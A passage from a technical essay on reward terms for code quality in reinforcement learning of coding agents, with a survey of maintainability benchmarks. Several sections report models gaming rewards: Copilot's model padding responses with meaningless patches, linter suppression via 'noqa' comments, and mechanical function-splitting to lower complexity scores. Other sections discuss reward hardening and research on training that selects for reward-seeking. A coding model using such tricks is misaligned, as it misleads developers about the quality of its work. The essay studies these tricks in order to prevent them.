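Here x is a weighted sum of the tokens used for thinking, tool calls, tool output and the final message, plus the number of tool calls and turns. The constants k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of x add 2 to the penalty, while going from 99 to 102 adds only 0.3. Extra effort therefore adds more to the penalty on an easy task than on a hard one. Cursor's developers found that the penalty taught the model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel.

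The developers also saw the model leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and, at times, use only the terminal and ignore its other tools. They sometimes added further rewards to correct such behaviour, but they don't establish which term, if any, had caused either habit, and they don't report how well the corrections worked.

The length penalty may explain why the model put its reasoning in comments, but only if it weights tool-call tokens less than thinking tokens. The model writes comments through tool calls, and the penalty counts those tokens too. Cursor doesn't give the weights. The reward for coding style might instead have favoured commented code. Or writing out the reasoning just before a difficult line might have helped the model get that line right, in which case the test reward alone could have reinforced the habit.

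The terminal habit has several possible causes too. One shell command can replace several tool calls, which lowers x. A model that never opens the to-do list also can't leave an item unfinished. Cursor would have to repeat part of the training, removing one term at a time, to tell these causes apart.

### Habits that no term rewards

Training can spread a habit even when no reward term favours it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this trait hitchhiking in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. They derive a version of the Price equation, which in evolutionary biology relates the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. In their version for GRPO, the advantage replaces reproductive success.

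Suppose four rollouts contain 40, 30, 10 and 20 words of comments, and only the first two pass their tests. Their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the covariance is

(40 + 30 − 10 − 20) ÷ 4 = 10

Because this is positive, the update makes long comments more common, even though the reward doesn't score comments. In tests on language models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched the measured changes in traits.

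Comments can become more common during training because a judge overrates them, which is gaming, or because they tend to appear in programs that pass, which is hitchhiking. In the first case, the developer should fix the judge. In the second, the judge isn't the cause, so the developer can either penalize the comments or accept them. A penalty could reduce correctness if writing comments had helped the model.

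Developers can use similar calculations to spot likely problems before reinforcement learning starts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using how often a model already shows a behaviour, and how large an advantage the behaviour brings under the reward, to predict how that behaviour will develop. A related equation predicted how much each reward component would rise, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Beam's developers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes against unwanted habits, such as needless Markdown formatting.

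A trainer could do the same for a quality term by sampling a few thousand rollouts, scoring them with the proposed reward, and checking whether those containing `noqa` have a positive average advantage. This would reveal the loophole before any update reinforced it, provided the model already used the trick occasionally.

### Copilot's bonus for several edits

The Copilot team gives an unusually detailed account of adding a rule to a reward and later removing it. Its model suggests edits to a programmer but doesn't run commands or complete whole tasks, so it is not a coding agent. The rule also differed from a diff term, which rewards fewer edits, because it rewarded more of them.

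A response can contain several patches, each changing one place in the code. The team wanted more patches per response because the editor shows the first and stores the others, so the programmer can accept one after another without waiting for the model. Early versions of the model mostly produced a single patch.

A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. In one version of the rule, a response gained 0.1 if it had two patches, gained 0.2 if it had three or more, and lost 0.1 if it had only one. The bonus applied only if the judge's score was at least 0.7, which was meant to keep the model from padding its responses with poor edits.

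That threshold leaves a lot of room for gaming. Suppose the right response is a single edit that the judge scores at 0.8, which the penalty reduces to 0.7. If the model added a second patch containing a pointless comment and the judge lowered its score to 0.7, the bonus would raise the total to 0.8. The padded response would get a higher reward than the single edit despite its lower judge score. A response with three patches and a judge score of 0.7 would end up with 0.9, the same as a single flawless edit.

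Another version raised the judge's score to the fourth power before making smaller adjustments of +0.05, +0.1 and −0.03. The single edit then gets 0.41 − 0.03 = 0.38, and the response with the pointless comment gets 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29. In this example, padding increases the reward only if the judge doesn't mark it down.

The Copilot team compared nine candidates trained with variations of the bonus and nine trained without it:

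| Median across nine candidates | With bonus | Without bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Patches per response | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Estimated acceptance rate | 30.7% | 34.4% |
| Estimated rejection rate | 21.6% | 23.0% |
| Acceptances per rejection | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| Patch validity error rate | 0.73% | 0.56% |

A patch is invalid if, for example, it gives a wrong line number or repeats existing code. The judge estimated the acceptance and rejection rates from recorded sessions, and no users took part in this comparison. The candidates trained with the bonus produced more patches, but their estimated acceptance rate was lower. The one exception to the pattern was the estimated rejection rate, which was slightly better with the bonus.

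The two groups differed in more than the bonus, so the team makes no statistical claims. The team found stronger evidence in the outputs, where models had learned to add meaningless patches such as trivial comments. This is gaming observed during training, although it is unclear from the table how much of the drop in quality it caused.

The team removed the bonus. Its final model from this phase still averaged 1.30 patches per response, against a target of 1.3, because the team had increased the share of training examples with several edits. Developers can sometimes teach a habit through examples instead of rewarding it.

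The team also decided to put trade-offs like this one into the judge's instructions, because it considered fixed rules easier to game. A judge can at least assess whether the second edit was worth making. But moving a preference into a judge doesn't make it safe from gaming, since the static judge for web pages rewarded longer code even without a rule about length.

### Grader boosting

The main Copilot judge already had 14 criteria when the team found that it failed to catch misplaced insertions. The team suspected that adding another criterion would make the judge less reliable on the rest, so it used a second judge to check for misplaced insertions. The team calls this method grader boosting, after gradient boosting, a statistical technique in which each new model corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

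The second judge runs only if the response or the reference solution contains an insertion. If it finds a misplaced one, the reward is 0. Otherwise the main judge's verdict stands. The second judge therefore can't increase the model's reward, whereas the patch-count bonus rewarded the model for adding material.

The share of insertions in the right place rose from 73.2% to 76.9% during the training stage that introduced the second judge. The team had also repeated its corrected examples of this fault five times in the training data, and it didn't test the two measures separately. The figures come from training tasks and vary a lot from step to step, so they are weak evidence that the second judge helped.

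The team used the same method against suggestions that were too short, adding a judge that rejected incomplete code, such as a function signature without the body that the reference included, or a test without its assertion. This judge and new training examples raised the average insertion from 38 to 59 characters. But longer suggestions didn't reliably solve the problem that users had revealed, since five of the later candidates still did significantly worse than the existing system on the number of characters that users kept.

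For a coding agent, a narrow judge could check only for needless validation, or only for helpers that pass every variable around. It would need to recognize when the validation or helper is legitimate, because a single false positive would eliminate the reward for a good program.

### Reward hardening

Before training, Cognition has human experts try to get past the graders, and the developers close the gaps the experts find. Teo and colleagues call this process reward hardening. For a linter term, an expert might try a `noqa` comment, then an edited configuration file, then a dummy use of an unused variable.

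Teo and colleagues report that several rounds of this process exposed many gaps in ordinary tests and significantly reduced false positives (bad solutions that the grader accepts). They give no figures and say that the method needs more research. They also report the effect only for tests, although Cognition's reward includes rubrics for code quality. Rubrics are more difficult to harden because people must first agree that the highly rated code is bad, whereas an expert can prove that a test has a gap by submitting a wrong program that passes.

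If developers find a loophole before the model learns to exploit it, they don't have to train the habit back out. But experts can only test the tricks they think of, while training involves an enormous number of rollouts. An expert probably wouldn't have predicted, for example, that Cursor's model would stop using most of its tools.

### Whether repairs move the gaming elsewhere

The main objection to all these repairs is that when developers close one loophole, the model starts exploiting another. The Qwen Team similarly argues that developers must keep rebuilding graders as models improve.

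The Copilot team's fix for a shortage of good completions had a side effect. The team added more completion examples to the training data, and the model began to repeat the line just before the insertion point, or a whole block of earlier code. The team then added a rule that marked such patches as invalid. Later candidates did better on the tests for duplication, but every later checkpoint the team evaluated still failed one of them. The duplication followed a change in the data, so it isn't clear that the model was exploiting the reward. None of these developers report patching one gamed term and then measuring whether other tricks became more common.

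The way GRPO works suggests that a model may switch to another trick after a repair, but won't always. Another trick spreads only if it appears in some rollouts and earns them a higher reward than their group's average. For example, if a trainer makes the linter ignore suppression comments, the model may start deleting the code that raised the warning, but only where no test covers that code. A trainer should therefore check which tricks would still raise the reward after a repair before starting the next run.

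Fixes to a gamed term can also penalize too much. The Copilot team tried penalizing clumsy but harmless patches as well as seriously faulty ones. Among twelve checkpoints, those trained with penalties only for serious faults generally completed more programs correctly, so the team dropped the stricter rule.

There is some evidence that developers can keep gaming low. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security startup, in which GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and above 10% for several models from other companies. The benchmark doesn't cover quality terms or identify what produced the low rates, but the large differences show that current training doesn't inevitably lead to heavy gaming.

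On balance, continual repair is worth the effort, because the agent will keep exploiting a known loophole if it is left open, while fixing it might not lead to a new one. But a term that needs one patch after another may take more work than its benefit justifies, and the developer should consider removing it, as the Copilot team did with its bonus.

### More graders and reward-seeking

Fixing a gamed term might also teach the model to work out what each grader rewards, rather than just another trick. This more general strategy is known as reward-seeking. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* analyses how training could select for such motivations, using the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score.

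Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler toy model to study when training should select for reward-seeking, and presents the hypothesis that more varied training makes this selection more likely. For example, if 1,000 groups of rollouts are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has at most 100 chances to be reinforced, while the habit of working out what the grader checks could have 1,000. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to dominate by the end of training.

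The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later checkpoints of o3 followed a grader's supposed preferences more closely than earlier ones. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) failed to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a small course project on a single model family, so it shows at most that the effect isn't universal.

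The hypothesis concerns variety in training, which adding a grader doesn't always increase. If a trainer adds the same linter to every task, the agent can learn a fixed habit, such as always declaring types, without thinking about the grader. If one task has a linter, another a rubric, and a third an agent that operates the finished product in a browser, no single habit satisfies all three. But the agent could raise its score on every task by working out what each grader rewards. A set of specialized graders might therefore close many individual loopholes and still strengthen reward-seeking.

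But a good grader also discourages reward-seeking. Training favors reward-seeking over honest work only where it earns more reward, and each closed loophole removes one of those cases. Which effect is larger for quality terms is an open question. A trainer could investigate it by training two copies of a model, one with the new grader and one without, and then giving both the test that Højmark and colleagues used.

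## Testing whether the code became better

A rising reward doesn't show that the code improved, so a gain counts only if it also appears on a measure that the training didn't optimise. Few researchers check this. In Kadam's October 2026 review, 70 of 628 studies measured any quality other than the one they targeted. Of the 124 that trained a model, 15 did.

### Choosing an independent measure

Running a second static analyzer is the easiest test, but it has to check for different things than the first. Ruff includes many of Pylint's rules, so a model trained to satisfy one will also do well on the other. Analyzers with less in common can disagree so much that it's hard to know which is right. Kadam cites a comparison in which Bandit reported security problems in 28% to 46% of programs, while CodeQL, another security analyzer, reported them in 9% to 17% of the same programs.

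A second model judge can assess names and structure, though someone should first compare its ratings with people's. In one test Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own judge, which corrected for code length, reached 0.79.

Blinded reviewers checked Robeyns and Aitchison's linter reward and Zhu, Lim and Kan's edit distance. Blinded review avoids depending on another automatic score, but reviewers may miss problems that appear only when someone has to change the code. A project's maintainers are stricter judges because they know its conventions and will have to maintain whatever they merge.

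The most direct test is to give someone a new task on the finished code and see whether they succeed and how much work it takes. This measures how easy the code is to change, but the result also depends on the task and on who does it.

Kadam recommends reporting any code-quality measure both for all programs and for the correct ones alone. Otherwise a model can look better just because more of its programs do nothing.

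### Best-of-n as a baseline

An agent that revises its code three times after reading analyzer reports has used four model calls. If its code is cleaner than a single first attempt, the improvement may come from the reports or from the extra calls. Kadam separated the two by comparing each technique with best-of-n sampling at the same number of calls. From the n programs, Kadam discarded those that failed the task's example tests, then picked the one with the lowest severity-weighted count of analyzer findings.

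Kadam first tested planning before coding, self-critique, review by a second model, retrieval of good examples, and prompts that ask for quality. Best-of-four matched or beat each technique in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on measures that its selection rule didn't use, including cognitive complexity and a judge's rating. Most of the improvement these techniques show over a single attempt therefore comes from making more model calls.

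Kadam then ran 66 published techniques on one model, Gemma 4 31B. By simple averages, 51 improved their target compared with a single attempt. Compared with best-of-n, only one did better by more than the margin of error, and 22 did worse by more than that margin. With 95% intervals, one or two of the 66 would come out ahead by chance alone. Many of the techniques targeted speed or security, so this result is only weak evidence about readability in particular.

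### Training on analyzer findings

Training needs a separate comparison because it changes the model's weights, so later users benefit without making extra calls. Kadam trained two Gemma 4 models with GRPO, rewarding programs that passed their tests and had no analyzer findings. The table compares the trained models with the untrained ones. Every method except the single attempt used four calls, and the trained models also used best-of-four.

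| Method | 31B: issues per 1,000 lines | 31B: judge's rating (1–5) | 26B: issues per 1,000 lines | 26B: judge's rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 28.9 | 3.96 |
| Best-of-four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 20.7 | 4.27 |
| Feeding findings back | 10.2 | 3.94 | 10.8 | 3.84 |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.9 | 4.51 | 14.0 | 4.44 |

Feeding the analyzer's findings back reduces the number of findings but also lowers the judge's rating. For the 26B model, the judge even preferred the single attempt.

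Reinforcement learning did better, removing about a third of the issues that best-of-four had left. The judge's rating held steady for one model and rose slightly for the other. Changes in cognitive complexity and in two human readers' ratings were within the margin of error. The readers scored the trained models' code 0.07 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of 0.26. The training did no visible harm to readability, but most of its benefit appeared only in the analyzer's issue count.

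Training that cut that count by a third hardly changed the readers' ratings, even though the count's correlation of −0.81 with Kadam's own ratings in a sample of 440 programs would make it look like an excellent proxy.

### Criteria written by maintainers

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark based on whether a maintainer would merge a patch. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks for 36 of their own repositories, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, they listed the criteria a patch must satisfy and marked some as blockers, which are criteria they would refuse to merge a patch for failing. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

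One task asked for a function that a program would use to print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is correct, but if someone later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of that warning will go there. The maintainer had classed this as a problem that must be fixed before the code could be accepted.

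The graders run tests and linters, and check that the agent changed only permitted files and stayed within a limit on changed lines. They also run the agent's own tests on the original code, where those tests must fail, since a test that passes before the fix doesn't detect the problem. A language model grades the remaining criteria, such as readability.

Each task's author checked for false positives by trying to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution past the graders, and also wrote an unusual but valid solution to make sure the graders accepted it. Lu and colleagues then analysed agents' attempts and report a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. They don't explain in the announcement who decided which verdicts were wrong. The figure concerns wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the rubric approves a poor design. Lu and colleagues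 also don't report checking whether maintainers would have merged the patches that passed.

In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores on FrontierCode, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Kadam ran a set of newer models in October, and the frontier models among them lost between 1.25 and 7.59 points for poor quality. If the rubric is right, these models lose far more points by failing to solve the task than by solving it untidily.

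FrontierCode may overlap with a model's training reward, because its linters, diff limits and model judge are also common quality terms. Its publisher, Cognition, used rubrics to train SWE-1.5. A high score for one of Cognition's models would therefore be weaker evidence of better code than the same score for a model trained only on tests.

### Agents extending their own code

FrontierCode grades one change at a time, whereas *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own earlier code. The current version has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent first writes a program that searches Python files, then extends it to JavaScript and C++, adds searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally supports three more languages. An agent that wrote Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite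 much of it at the second step.

At each step, the agent gets a new specification and its own code from the previous step, but not its earlier conversation. The specification covers only the program's required external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. The tests are hidden and include those from all earlier steps.

No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the steps.

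Orlanski and colleagues also measured two properties of the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity found in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, where each function counts as

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Verbosity averaged 0.44 for the agents and 0.19 for 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 for the agents and 0.34 for the repositories. Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' attempts, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human repositories. The comparison is rough because the agents were writing new command-line programs and services, while many of the repositories are mature libraries.

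An agent could easily lower the erosion score by splitting functions mechanically. The `quote` function from the section on complexity has 25 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is 12 × 5 = 60. If the rest of the program consists of simple functions with a total mass of 40, erosion is 60%. Cutting `quote` into `part_1`, `part_2` and `part_3` leaves no function with a complexity above 10, so erosion falls to zero. Splitting it sensibly, with one function per job, gives the same result. When Chapados and colleagues showed agents complexity measurements, the agents pushed a similar score close to zero, largely by splitting functions. Erosion is therefore a poor test of an agent trained to keep functions under a complexity limit, because the reward and the test measure nearly the same thing.

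The hidden tests at later steps are harder to game, and their results cast doubt on how much the erosion and verbosity scores matter. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and stayed the same for GPT-5.3 Codex. The longer instructions may have distracted the models from the task, which could hide a benefit from the cleaner code.

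### The same task on clean and messy code

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested the effect of clean code more directly by making two versions of each of six repositories. In three cases, agents added the kinds of problem that SonarQube reports to a clean repository. In the other three, they cleaned up a messy one. Both versions had to behave the same and pass essentially the same tests.

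Trivedi and Schmitt then wrote 33 tasks, mostly in the parts of the code where the versions differed most. They had Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each task ten times per version. Across these 660 trials, the agent passed an average of 91.3% of hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On the clean versions, though, it read 7.1% fewer tokens, wrote 8.5% fewer, and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often.

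The saving came mainly from tasks that involved several modules, where the agent read 10.7% fewer tokens. On tasks inside a single complex method or class, it read 1.8% more. The cleanup had often moved the complexity of these methods into helpers, which gave the agent more places to look.

Splitting code into helper functions helped the agent when the main logic moved into the helpers. In one repository, the cleanup turned two functions several hundred lines long into short dispatchers with about ten named helpers each, and the agent read 35% fewer tokens because it could search for the helper it needed. In another, the cleanup added helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and the agent read 8% more tokens.

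The results behind these averages vary a lot. In a typical set of ten identical trials, the highest input-token count was about 2.5 times the lowest. Excluding six control tasks, the clean version took fewer input tokens on 16 tasks and more on 11, a split that could easily arise by chance.

Both researchers work for SonarSource, which sells SonarQube, the tool used to define "clean" in the experiment. They also chose the repositories, three of which belong to the company, and wrote the tasks. The company has an interest in showing that clean code saves money, so the 7% to 8% saving needs independent replication. The unchanged success rate is easier to trust because it goes against that interest.

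### Building on agent-written code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares agent-written and human-written code as starting points for further work. Its method, CodeThread, takes a benchmark task and deletes the bodies of the functions involved. An agent rewrites them, and Patel and colleagues keep the result only if it passes the old tests and doesn't already solve the original task. The agent then attempts the original task twice, once with the rewritten functions and once with the human ones.

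The test covered four models on four benchmarks. The models' success rate was lower on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, by up to 13.1 percentage points. It was higher in three and equal in one. Some of the gap may be due to memorization, since the models had probably seen the human versions of these public repositories in training.

Patel and colleagues then tested which features predicted the successful version in the 405 cases where the agent succeeded on only one. Differences in the starting code's cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity and length predicted almost nothing. When the versions differed in how they checked input or handled errors, the odds that the agent succeeded only on the human version were 1.83 times as high.

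The delivery shop can illustrate this. The first line below is from the original pricing function and the second is a plausible rewrite:

```python
cost = BASE[speed] + 2 * weight
```

```python
cost = BASE.get(speed, 5) + 2 * weight
```

The original and the rewrite both give the right price for every service the shop offers. For an unknown service, the original raises an error and the rewrite charges the standard price. If no test covers that case, the rewrite passes. Suppose the next task is to show customers a message when a service is unavailable. An agent that relies on the error will succeed with the original and fail with the rewrite, although the two are equally simple and neither has a linter finding.

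The twelve features together explained only a small part of the outcomes. The estimates for complexity were imprecise, so complexity could still have a moderate effect.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents over longer sequences. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three changes each, taken from the histories of 50 Python repositories. The agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier code. The task and tests are the same both times, so the difference in success measures the effect of the starting code.

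In 1,996 such comparisons, covering five agent systems and two models, agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points if the earlier tests also had to pass. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the agent's code was already failing some of those tests before the new task began. When the code passed them all and the agent hadn't accidentally solved the next task in advance, the solve rate was 2.7 points higher on the agent's own code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

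Pan and colleagues also tested six properties of the earlier changes, including size and cognitive complexity. None predicted when an agent would solve a task on the developers' code but fail it on its own. Lower complexity did predict some of the opposite cases, in which the agent succeeded only on its own code.

Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even when the code passed its tests, while Pan and colleagues did not. One possible reason is that CodeThread has the agent rewrite the functions that the next task concerns, whereas more than a quarter of the later tasks in SWE-Maintain were unrelated to the earlier changes. But both studies suggest that wrong or altered behaviour hinders later agents more than high complexity does. Better tests may therefore help the next agent more than a complexity term in the reward would.

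The quality terms may still be useful despite these results. None of these experiments tested an agent trained with a quality term. The sequences were also short, half of the repositories in SWE-Maintain had fewer than 1,750 lines, and the next programmer was always an agent. People may depend more on readable code than agents do. In the Cursor study by He and colleagues, projects whose complexity rose added less code the following month.

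### Rewarding the next change

If the goal is code that is easy to change, a trainer could put the next change into the reward. After a rollout passes its tests, a second agent would get the resulting repository and a new task that the first agent hadn't seen. The reward could then be

reward = t + w × f if every test passes, and t otherwise

where t is the share of tests passed, f is the share of follow-up attempts that succeed, and w is a weight. A follow-up attempt should count as successful only if the earlier tests still pass. All rollouts in a GRPO group would get the same follow-up task, so its difficulty would largely cancel out.

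Follow-up tasks could come from a project's history, as in SWE-Maintain, but the project's existing tests may not be suitable. Pan and colleagues had to write new tests for 108 of their 300 changes, and 26% of the inherited failures involved names or function signatures that differed from those the tests required. A reward based on such tests would partly measure whether the agent guessed the names the developers chose. SlopCodeBench avoids this problem by testing programs only from the outside.

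The larger obstacle is compute. With four rollouts and eight follow-up attempts on each, a group needs 36 complete agent runs instead of four. GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per step on SlopCodeBench. At that price per run, the 32 additional runs would cost about $48 per group.

Eight attempts would also give a very noisy score. If the second agent succeeds about half the time and two designs differ by 5.6 points (the average gap in SWE-Maintain), the trainer would need about 640 attempts on each design before the difference was twice its standard error. Noise averages out over many groups in training, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would amplify the noise whenever every rollout passes. Counting the second agent's tokens instead wouldn't help much, because token use varied widely in the SonarSource trials.

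An agent could game this reward too, most simply by building features nobody has asked for in the hope that one of them is the next task. In SWE-Maintain, the agent's earlier changes had already solved the next task in about 1.5% of the cases that Pan and colleagues checked, even though no reward encouraged this. A trainer could run the follow-up tests before the second agent starts and give no credit if they already pass. That wouldn't catch half-built features or unused extension points, which add code that later programmers have to read.

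The first agent could also leave notes for the second. Many would also help people, such as a comment naming another file that has to change at the same time. Others might help only a particular model. If both agents are the same model, training could favour a style that this model handles well and people find strange. Using several models for the follow-up tasks would reduce this risk, though the models might share preferences that people don't have.

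No published training run appears to have used such a reward. Kadam lists judges, analyzers, tests, profilers and learned reward models as the signals for the 124 training studies. SlopCodeBench, CodeThread and SWE-Maintain only evaluate finished models.

The same procedure takes far fewer resources as a final test. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with the quality term and one without, give both the same tasks, and keep the tasks that both pass. An agent from another company would then attempt the next change on each model's code. In SWE-Maintain, 619 comparisons were enough to measure a difference to within about 3.3 points. A test of that size could miss a small benefit, but it would detect a large one without relying on a linter, a complexity score or a judge.
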